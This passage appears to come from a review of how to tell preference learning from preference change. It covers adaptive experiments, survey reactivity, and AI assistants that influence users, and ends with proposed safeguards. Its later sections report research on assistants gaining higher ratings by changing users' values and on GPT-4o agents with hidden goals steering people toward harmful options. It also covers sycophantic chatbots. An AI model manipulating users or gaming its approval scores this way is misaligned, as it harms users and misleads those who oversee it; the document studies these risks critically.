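The loop requires recalculating the design after each response, which neither version does. Aushev, Clarte and colleagues (2023) developed a method that does, in *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection*. It looks for a probe for which predicted responses vary across the models, but each model, with its parameters fixed, predicts a response with little uncertainty. In most of their simulated cases, this took less than a minute, compared with about an hour for competing methods. The speed matters because participants are unlikely to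 wait an hour for the next question.

Aushev and colleagues assume that each person's parameters stay the same throughout the experiment. A model of preference change can satisfy this assumption by treating the date and size of the change as parameters. For example, if Maya's taste for tea rose by 2 in April, the date and size of that change are still the same in June. The assumption fails if her tastes change during the experiment in a way that none of the models describes.

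### Sensitivity to priors

In an adaptive experiment, the experimenter uses the prior both to choose which responses to collect and to interpret them. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, simulated what happens when the prior doesn't match the participants.

When the experimenter had the right model and was estimating its parameters, adaptive design learned faster than a fixed set of questions, even with a wrong prior. In a simulated ability test, adaptive design with a wrong prior did better than the fixed questions with the correct prior.

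Choosing between models was much less reliable. Sloman and colleagues compared two accounts of how the chance of remembering something falls over x seconds:

power law: P(remember) = a × (x + 1)^(−b)

exponential: P(remember) = a × e^(−bx)

In both the power law and the exponential model, a is the chance of remembering immediately and b is the rate of forgetting. Assuming that every value of b from 0 to 1 is equally likely can bias the comparison between them. With b at 0.5 and a at 1, the power law predicts that someone will remember about 30% of items after ten seconds, while the exponential predicts less than 1%. Data from a person who forgets slowly but exponentially can therefore seem to support the power law.

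In these simulations, the data at first favoured the wrong model, and adaptive design made the problem worse. It kept choosing delays at which the two models, given the mistaken prior, seemed to disagree most. A fixed schedule included more delays that seemed uninformative but could correct the prior. Bayesian updating should find the right model if the experiment runs long enough, but people can answer only a limited number of questions.

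Maya's case has the same weakness. The figure of 0.7 assumed an 80% chance that she would believe the news about the coffee. If only 20% of people in her office would believe it, someone who had learned about caffeine would switch with probability 0.4. Six in ten learners would stay with tea, and an experimenter still using 0.7 would give each of them a 27% probability of having learned and wrongly diagnose preference change. The diagnosis also depends on the prior for each explanation. After a switch, an experimenter who started with a 20% probability of learning would reach only 47%, while one who started at 50% would reach 78%.

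One remedy is to estimate the parameters first. In a study of how people trade off sooner and later rewards, Cavagnaro and others spent three quarters of each experiment doing this before trying to separate the models. This takes time, and each participant had to complete 80 trials. An experimenter can also use data from earlier participants to improve the prior for later ones. In Maya's office, the experimenter could ask a few colleagues whether they believe the coffee is decaffeinated before using the news as a probe.

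The experimenter can also choose probes that reduce uncertainty about the explanation and its parameters together. Sloman and colleagues hoped that this would balance the two goals, but it had no consistent advantage in their simulations. They recommend simulating the whole experiment beforehand with several different populations. If the simulations often lead to the wrong model for one population, the experimenter knows not to trust the design unless she can rule that population out.

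### Preferences that change during the questions

Adaptive methods can also go wrong when people's preferences change partway through. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Active learning means letting an algorithm choose which questions to ask. The simulated people compared pairs of cases by scoring each case as a weighted sum of its features, and the algorithm tried to learn the weights from up to 50 answers.

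Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two active methods, including a Bayesian one that selects the question with the highest mutual information. Each person's feature weights changed at the 10th, 20th or 30th question. Some people began to rely on a single feature, others went from using one feature to many, and others adopted entirely new weights.

Before the change, both active methods predicted people's choices more accurately than random questioning did. After the change, the Bayesian method usually regained its lead over random questioning when there were five features. This took about ten questions when people narrowed their attention to their most important feature at question 10, and up to 20 after a complete change of weights. With ten features, the Bayesian method often did no better than random questioning, or did worse, especially when the change was drastic or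 came at question 20 or 30.

The algorithms fitted one set of weights to all the answers, including those from before the change. Random questioning also produced outdated answers, but didn't use them to choose the next question. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when Keswani and colleagues added random errors to people's answers, but lost most of it when they instead made the weights fluctuate around a fixed average from one question to the next.

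The simulations show that an algorithm can ask the questions it calculates to be most informative and still learn less than it would from random questions. They involved no real people, and they don't show how often preferences change this much within 50 questions.

A designer who allows for change would include some repeats, which Amin and Singh's greedy rule scores at zero. In the office where 10% of answers flipped within a session and 10% of rankings really reversed over a week, repeating the choice between two drinks after a week gives 0.21 bits of information about whether that ranking has reversed. Maya's repeated choice gave only 0.008 bits about why she had changed.

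### Deciding when to ask, inform, wait or act

An AI assistant faces a similar problem, but it also has to do something useful for the person. Suppose an assistant orders drinks for Maya's new office, where the supplier offers either decaf or tea. Decaf is the right order if she gave up coffee for her sleep, and tea is right if her tastes have changed. At each point the assistant can ask her a question, tell her something, wait and watch what she drinks, or place the order. Leaving aside any incentive to influence her answers, its best option satisfies

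value now = the larger of: (a) the chance that the best order is right, and (b) the expected value after the best probe − the cost of that probe

Asking, informing and waiting all count as probes here. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely and the right order is worth 1. Telling Maya about decaf subtracts 0.1 from that value and has the effects described earlier. Asking why she drinks tea subtracts 0.02, and her answer will be right 65% of the time under either explanation. Waiting a week subtracts 0.05.

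| First step | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Order now | 0.50 |
| Ask, then order | 0.63 |
| Inform, then order | 0.65 |
| Wait, then order | 0.45 |

The assistant should tell her about decaf and then place the order. It isn't worth also asking her, because her answer could not outweigh her response to the news. Waiting is a poor choice because both explanations predict that she will keep drinking tea, though it would be more useful if she were about to find out about decaf anyway.

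Telling Maya about the decaf also lets her choose for herself, a benefit the calculation leaves out. The assistant may then not need to know why she changed. It needs to know mainly when it has to choose for her or predict how she will respond to something else.

Answering questions is a burden even for people who answer perfectly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan's *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user who wants something with n features, such as a holiday, and an assistant that asks about k of them and guesses the rest. The user's utility is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses. Users come from two groups with opposite tastes, so an answer about one feature is a clue to the others. The clue is imperfect because each user departs from her group on any given feature with probability p.

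Suppose there are ten features and the groups are equally large. If p is 0.1, asking nothing gives an expected utility of 5, one question gives 7.4 and two give 6.6. The first answer shows fairly reliably which group the user belongs to, so a second adds little information. If p is 0.4, asking nothing still gives 5 but one question gives only 4.7, so the assistant should guess without asking. Park and colleagues assume that users know their own preferences, so their model doesn't cover someone who has never tasted celeriac and is wrong about whether she would like it.

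#### Helping someone who is still learning

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) introduced a model for that situation, which extends the slot-machine problem from the music experiment to two players. In each round, a person requests an option, and a robot decides whether to provide it or substitute another. The person then experiences a reward, which the robot never sees. Each option has a fixed average reward, which the person has to discover.

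A robot that assumes a person already knows what she likes can keep her from finding out. Suppose Maya tries tea, gets a bad cup and goes back to requesting coffee. If the robot always brings whatever she has requested most often, she may never taste tea again, and each further request for coffee will seem to confirm that she prefers it. Chan and colleagues proved that a person and robot interacting this way can get stuck permanently. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, learners using four of the five learning strategies tested did worse with a robot that treated them as fully informed than with no robot.

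Robots that had the right model of how the person learned could help. In a version where the robot either chose an option itself or let the person choose, the trained robot first chose a range of options for her to try, then watched what she chose, and finally provided the option that seemed best.

Someone who learns badly alone can be easy to help. One simple strategy is to repeat an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. A person using it never settles on the best option, but the robot can infer from each request how the last round went. With the robot's help, simulated people using this strategy scored an average of 3.5 points less over the 50 rounds than if they had always had the best option. The best unassisted strategy fell short by 3.2 points. The robot's success depended on knowing roughly how people learned, and several robots that assumed the wrong learning strategy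 did harm.

#### Helping someone whose preferences vary

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who know exactly what they want but may want something different in each round. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows the preference that determines it. In this version, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and then both see the reward. Part of the difficulty is that the two have to work out what each of her actions should signal.

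The paper gives efficient algorithms for both players. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. After T rounds, the total shortfall from this 63% benchmark grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), or to √T if the players agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 1,000 without a code and 100 with one. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

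These guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. The preferences may vary in any way, but they can't respond to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how the guarantees can fail otherwise, using a person who has three possible preferences but only two signals. A fixed code can communicate two of the three preferences, so the best one in hindsight succeeds in at least two thirds of rounds. But an adversary who knows the players' strategies and history can always pick a preference that they have at most a 50% chance of communicating. The players therefore fall short of the best fixed code by at least a sixth of the rounds, however long they play. The guarantees don't cover Maya, because her preferences may respond to her assistant. But no adversary is choosing her preferences to defeat it, so this result doesn't show that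 helping her is hopeless.

An assistant can't use either model to tell why someone's choices changed. Suppose Maya requests coffee for two weeks and then tea for two weeks. In the model by Chan and colleagues, tea was either always better for her or always worse, so the robot can explain her switch only as learning, exploration or error. In the model by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, she always knows what she wants, so a lasting switch would normally mean that her preference had changed. The first robot might settle on tea permanently, while the second assistant would keep following each new request. To find out which explanation was right, an assistant would need a model that allows both her beliefs and her values to change, along with a probe such as the news about decaf.

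## When the probe, or the AI system running it, influences the person

An assistant that tells Maya about decaf, or only asks why she drinks tea, may change what she drinks next. Researchers call this reactivity, the tendency of a measurement to alter what it measures. It can produce the kind of change the experimenter wants to explain.

Zwane, Zinman and colleagues found reactivity in ordinary household surveys. *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates* (2011) covers five field experiments, three on health and two on small loans, in which they randomly chose whom to survey and then measured later behaviour without relying on self-reports. In the health experiments, the survey increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance. In the loan experiments, they found no effect on borrowing. They suggest limited attention as a cause,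 since a survey can remind people of something they had neglected.

The people they left alone were an unprobed control group. Suppose an experimenter asks half the coffee drinkers in Maya's office how well they sleep. A month later these people drink tea on 30% of days, while the rest still drink it on 20%. The question has raised tea drinking by 10 percentage points. Without the control group, the experimenter would have seen people move towards tea with no new information, and she would have reported preference change under the basic rule. Chen and Risen's control group, which chose between the art prints only after ranking them twice, worked in a similar way.

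Questions can also change how people respond to a later message. Suppose a message about caffeine raises tea drinking from 20% to 40% among people who weren't questioned beforehand, but from 30% to 70% among people who were. An experiment that questioned everyone would estimate the message's effect at 40 points, twice its effect on people who weren't questioned. To detect this, an experiment needs four groups, one for each combination of question and message. Zwane and colleagues found that frequent surveys about diarrhoea caused this kind of bias in their estimates of how much cleaner source water helped.

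Even without an unprobed group, a study can sometimes put an upper limit on the effect of asking. In the water experiment in *Clear Waters, Bright Futures*, only 1.5% of the households that answered surveys but received no information began purifying their water. Unless something else discouraged these households from purifying, the surveys alone can't have persuaded more than 1.5% of them. The surveys could still have made the households that did receive information more responsive to it.

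The experimenter also has to measure an unprobed group without alerting it. *Can Simple Psychological Interventions Increase Preventive Health Investment?* tested household water for chlorine on unannounced visits, but a survey of the same households two weeks earlier might have reminded them to add it. The paper considers this unlikely because the survey already showed an effect on child diarrhoea, so people had probably started adding chlorine before it.

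### An assistant that gains by changing what someone wants

Unlike most survey teams, an AI assistant may have a stake in how people's habits change if its developers train it to earn good ratings from the same people it influences.

The dynamic-reward model that Carroll and colleagues introduced makes this problem explicit. Carroll and colleagues start from the usual model, with states, actions and one fixed reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, and let the system's actions change it:

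probability of what comes next = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward for a step = R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and θ′ is the person's next cognitive state. Each θ has its own reward function, which can rate any step, including steps from before the person reached that θ. So the designer has to decide which functions' ratings count.

Suppose an assistant brings Maya a drink on each of two afternoons. She knows that coffee costs her some sleep and doesn't mind. The assistant can bring coffee, or it can bring tea and talk so vividly about bad nights that she becomes, permanently, an enthusiast for sleep. She rates the two actions like this:

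| Maya's values | Coffee | Tea with the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Before any talk | 1 | −1 |
| After a talk | −1 | 2 |

Over the two afternoons, the total depends on which values do the rating:

| Plan | Her original values | Her values at the start of each afternoon | Her final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee twice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tea with the talk twice | −2 | 1 | 4 |

An assistant scored on Maya's final approval earns 4 by changing what she wants and 2 by giving her what she already wanted. Her approval is sincere, but it comes from values that the assistant gave her, which is the weakness Harman found in reasoning from future gladness. Scoring each afternoon by her values at the time only delays the problem. Over four afternoons, coffee earns 4, while the talk earns −1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 5. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for models with two possible reward functions and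 an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed person gives higher ratings on average in the long run, an assistant that maximises ratings as they arrive and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

The same numbers could also describe a good assistant. Suppose Maya had always cared about sleep but didn't know that coffee was reducing hers, and the assistant simply explained the evidence. Her low rating of the first cup of tea would then be a mistake, and her final rating would be the better guide. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their example, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can look desirable if the same mathematics is given a different story.

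So final approval is a reasonable score if Maya learned, but a dangerous one if the assistant changed her values. The designer needs to know which happened before choosing the score, but much of the evidence comes from conversations that the assistant controls. Choosing probes by how much they reduce uncertainty about what Maya will want next wouldn't help, because a message that made everyone want tea would remove that uncertainty.

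### Eight ways to score the assistant

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such an assistant:

| What the assistant maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Ratings by the person's values at each moment | Rewards creating values that are easier to satisfy |
| Ratings by her final values | Ignores any objection she had before the influence |
| Ratings by her initial values | Can hold her to values she would have outgrown |
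| Ratings by the values she would have developed without the assistant | Gives up on helping her improve on those values, and can still reward influence |
| Ratings at each moment, with her values required to develop as they would have without the assistant | Often permits little except inaction |
| The immediate rating only | Can reward tricks that pay off at once, such as clickbait |
| Ratings by one set of values that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which values are correct |
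| An outcome that all her possible values rate at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

Using a person's initial values can fail badly, although it seems the obvious way to stop an assistant from gaining by manipulation. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

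The last objective in the table is the most cautious. If bringing coffee counts as inaction in Maya's example, the talk fails the test because it ranks lower by her original values. No other plan passes either, so the assistant must bring coffee on both afternoons. This protects her from manipulation but also prevents the assistant from doing something she would object to now and rightly welcome later.

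Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either risks causing undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They assume that the designer knows all the person's possible reward functions and how each action changes them. No designer of a real assistant knows this, so the practical problem is harder than the one they analyse.

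Their definition of influence is useful even without a solution. A system influences a person's reward function if it makes the function's likely course differ from what it would have been had the system done nothing. An unprobed control group lets us estimate the course without the system's influence, but only for a group of similar people, not for Maya alone.

### Experiments with manipulative assistants

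In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how far a conversation can move people's stated preferences. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents, all built on GPT-4o, and to either financial or emotional problems. Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Every scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options out of 10, discussed them with the agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

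The neutral agent's instructions were to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of promoting one particular harmful option, and the third agent had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, the average ratings moved like this:

| Agent | Good option, before and after | Promoted option, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.22 → 7.22 | 5.53 → 5.74 |
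| Manipulative | 6.41 → 5.81 | 5.54 → 7.04 |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 6.49 → 5.15 | 5.89 → 7.55 |

Participants switched to a harmful option, either from the good one or from another harmful one, in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the agent that also had tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral agent. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The list of tactics made little difference, so a hidden goal was enough to raise the rates.

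The ratings show that the manipulation worked, but not whether it changed beliefs or values. One of the harmful products had a low price and recurring fees. Suppose a participant starts at 8 for its features and subtracts 3 because she expects $100 in fees, which gives it a 5. After the conversation she rates it 7. She may now falsely believe the fees will be only about $33, or she may still expect $100 but mind it a third as much, which would be a change in values. Her two ratings would be the same either way.

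The agents' tactics could have changed participants' beliefs or their values. In the financial scenarios, the agent with tactics made up information in 3.9% of its replies, which could create false beliefs. It tried to associate the promoted option with pleasure in 29.8% of replies and steered attention away from drawbacks in 23.1%. These two tactics could affect values or attention without creating false beliefs. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary user with a fixed budget and stated needs, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean that their own values had changed.

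Sabour and colleagues could have learned more by asking participants how much they expected each product to cost. They also told everyone at the end which options were harmful and why, so a third set of ratings a week later would have shown whether the correction undid the shift. If it did, false beliefs would be a likely explanation. If the shift persisted in people who accepted the correction, that would suggest something more was involved.

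Participants' opinions of the agents would not have reliably revealed the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those who talked to the manipulative agent found it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. More participants mentioned such signs with the agent that had tactics (28.9%).

Everyone in this experiment talked to an AI system, so it shows how manipulation compares with neutral advice, but not how taking advice compares with taking none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also had people make some decisions without a chat. The experimenters gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 types, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the experimenters then randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot instructed to be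 more sycophantic, which means flattering users and supporting what they already think.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, being 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet after chatting with it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect, but did not leave people significantly further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected ordinary AI advice to drive people apart.

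The group with no chat corrects the impression that sycophantic advice makes people more extreme. A reader could easily have gotten that impression from comparing the two chatbots alone, because the more sycophantic one left people further apart. The no-chat group doesn't measure every kind of reactivity, though, because its members also had to state a leaning, which may have affected their final choices.

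The experiment also provides some evidence about why people changed their answers. On questions with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that people learned something. Questions of taste or morality have no correct answer to check against, so a change in answers could reflect learning, preference change or a shift in attention.

### Questions that change the answers

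An assistant can change a person's answers without changing what she believes about the options or what she values in them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The training algorithm has to assume some rule that people use to make these judgements, and the researchers tried to get people to follow that rule.

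They taught participants a driving game with fixed rewards. Each move cost 1 point, each coin earned 1, and reaching the goal earned 50. Participants then compared short stretches of driving. One possible rule is to add up the points within each stretch, which the researchers call partial return. Another, called regret, measures how far a stretch falls short of the best possible driving:

regret = best total available from the start − (points in the stretch + best total available from where it ends)

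Suppose one car makes three moves away from the goal and picks up three coins, while another makes three moves straight towards it and picks up none. The first car scores 0 over these moves and the second scores −3, so partial return favours the first. But the first car is now six moves further from the goal than the second. If there are no other coins to collect, its final total will be 3 points lower, so regret favours the second. Someone who knows the rewards perfectly could therefore defend choosing either car.

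Displaying one of the two statistics beside each stretch shifted people's choices towards the rule that uses it, even though nobody told them to use it. Training people in either rule also shifted their choices towards that rule, at least within the same game. Changing only the question had smaller and less predictable effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, but asking which path showed better decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards regret instead.

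The wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Still, together with the larger experiment on displayed statistics, they show that the way people are asked about their preferences can change their answers while the rewards stay fixed. If an assistant asked Maya in January which drink she preferred, and in June which was the better decision, she might answer coffee and then tea without having learned anything or changed what she values. A software update that rewords the question could therefore look like a preference change in thousands of users at once.

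Telling people what their answers are for can also change those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people answered differently when they believed an AI system would learn from their answers, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. Maya might similarly tell an assistant that she wants tea, hoping the assistant will keep her to a resolution.

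### How well current assistants ask

These risks would matter less if assistants asked good questions when they were unsure and otherwise left people's preferences alone. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested eight language models on simulated conversations in five languages. Given the evidence at each point, a user's preference was established, uncertain or revised (replaced by newer evidence).

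Dey and colleagues first asked people which kinds of reply they liked in each situation, then used the results to decide which strategies were suitable. When a preference was established, people chose replies that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, they did so only 8.5% of the time, and most of their other choices were split almost evenly between replies that asked for missing information, checked whether the old preference still held, or offered several options.

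When the models wrote their own replies, they used a suitable strategy 83.1% of the time for established preferences, 36.9% for uncertain ones and 47.9% for revised ones. Their usual mistake was to act on the old preference. When they only had to pick a reply from four candidates, two of them suitable, they succeeded 82.4% of the time under uncertainty and 83.5% after a revision. They also carried out a strategy 95% of the time when told which one to use. They had the most trouble deciding to ask, and prompts that explained the strategies did not reliably fix this. The tested models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better.

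The benchmark records when each preference changed and its old and new values, but not whether the user learned something or came to value something else. In one example, a user who likes savoury food starts exploring bakeries and later says she has come to enjoy something sweet. She may have discovered a taste she always had or acquired a new one. An assistant can score well by detecting the change without determining which of these happened.

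*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a preference change that the user never announces. It simulated six months of conversation for each of 360 users, whose preferences sometimes changed after life events such as a new job. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference. The model then has to pick the reply that suits the user's current preference from five options. Often, one of the other options fits the old preference.

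The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall this low because Li and colleagues kept only questions that all five models on a panel, including some of the 25, had answered wrongly without the conversation history. On average, the outdated option made up 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with 25% if errors were evenly spread. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The models tended to favor old preferences, but most of their errors must have had other causes.

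A test of two newer models gives clearer evidence that inferring the change is difficult. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% with the full history. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points over its score with only the relevant conversations, and raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 11 points. Asking the user a short question might have provided the same information.

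HorizonBench records the life event behind every change, which is more than Dey and colleagues record, but the event alone does not show why it led to the change. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. She may have learned that direct advice works better for her, have less time than before, or have stopped valuing open-ended discussion.

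Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often events should change preferences in the simulation. Participants described an experience they had planned, named six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences before and after. In 17.5% of 470 cases, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may reflect inconsistent rating, and some may be reactivity, because participants had first thought about which preferences the event might change. Their written explanations of what changed could be more useful than the ratings for telling learning from preference change.

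The third benchmark includes only preference learning. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, model a shopper who has a target item but is at first aware of only some of the features that matter to her. The target fixes her preferred value for each feature, so the assistant can help her find out what suits her but can't change it.

The help the shopper needs depends on the feature. She can state her budget when asked, but may need to see examples before she knows which neckline she likes, or hear an explanation before she can choose between two fabrics. In the resulting benchmark, CoShop, an assistant talks with her for up to five turns and then recommends five items. She picks one based on the features she has become aware of. None of the five models tested led her to the right item more than 56% of the time in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3%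 when it received all her preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to help her discover them.

Saracay and colleagues call this process constructing preferences, but by the definitions used here it is preference learning. Real shoppers may be easier to influence than the simulated one. In a study of 25 people imagining that they were buying a sweater, participants who asked for an explanation of a feature could afterwards state a preference about it 75% of the time. The explanation may have helped them discover what suited them or suggested what to want. An assistant that performs well on CoShop would be good at teaching, but the benchmark can't show whether it would teach a real person honestly, because no explanation can change the simulated shopper's values.

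### Safeguards

A developer who wants to know what an assistant is doing to people could start by randomising the content of its messages. Suppose the office tests four groups of coffee drinkers, and then measures how often they choose tea:

| What the assistant does | Tea |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Asks about sleep | 26% |
| Asks, then describes a study that found ten minutes of lost sleep | 34% |
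| Asks, then describes a study that found an hour of lost sleep | 50% |

The question adds 6 points and the first message another 8. The last two groups form an active control experiment, in which the larger loss of sleep adds 16 more. A single before-and-after comparison would combine all three effects.

Someone other than the assistant should write and assign the messages. If the assistant can improvise, it may describe the hour more vividly than the ten minutes, or save its best arguments for people who seem easy to persuade. If the conversation has to be unscripted, the developer can at least measure its content afterwards. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model rate their transcripts, then checked its ratings against human ones.

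A separate party should also measure the results. An assistant that asks for its own ratings can choose when and how to ask, and even small changes in wording can change the answers. The office could instead use the kitchen's purchase records or have someone else ask a fixed question. This makes the measurement less biased but doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to influence the person. In the two-afternoon example, Maya really approves of the talk at the end, so an independent interviewer would also report a score of 4. The developer therefore has to avoid rewarding the assistant for that approval, at least until there is evidence that it came from learning.

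An unprobed control group is the best check on influence that nobody intended, but it measures only the average effect. If an assistant pushed half of its users towards tea and the other half towards coffee, the average could match that of the unprobed group. Comparing the spread of choices in the two groups, as well as the averages, would often reveal this. For a single user, the nearest substitute is to switch off the assistant's suggestions in randomly chosen weeks. This can detect influence that fades quickly, but not a lasting change, which would carry over into the weeks without suggestions.

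A delayed follow-up helps identify lasting changes, but it can't by itself separate learning from a real change in values, since both may persist. It is more informative if the experimenter first corrects any false or one-sided claims, because a choice that rested on them should then reverse. The follow-up is also a probe, so it may influence the person too. The experimenter could contact some people both immediately and later, and others only later, to see whether the first contact affected the second answer.

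Consent is harder to combine with good measurement. If the assistant warns Maya that its next message may make her care more about sleep, she will read the message differently. Sabour and colleagues presented their experiment as a study of personalised AI assistance and explained its real purpose only at the end. They reduced the risk by using hypothetical choices, excluding people who reported physical or mental illness, and telling everyone afterwards which options were harmful. Those precautions suit a one-hour experiment better than an assistant someone uses every day, because everyday choices are real and there may be no natural end when the assistant's purpose can be explained.

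Maya could instead agree in advance to certain kinds of probe without knowing when they will come. She might accept true messages in plain language and occasional repeated questions, but refuse anything meant to change what she cares about. The office would also need permission to use purchase records from the unprobed group, and asking for it could make people think about their drinks. If the office asks everyone before assigning them to groups, the effect will be the same in each group and won't distort the comparison. The results will still describe only those who agreed, and the people who refuse may be those who would react most strongly to influence.
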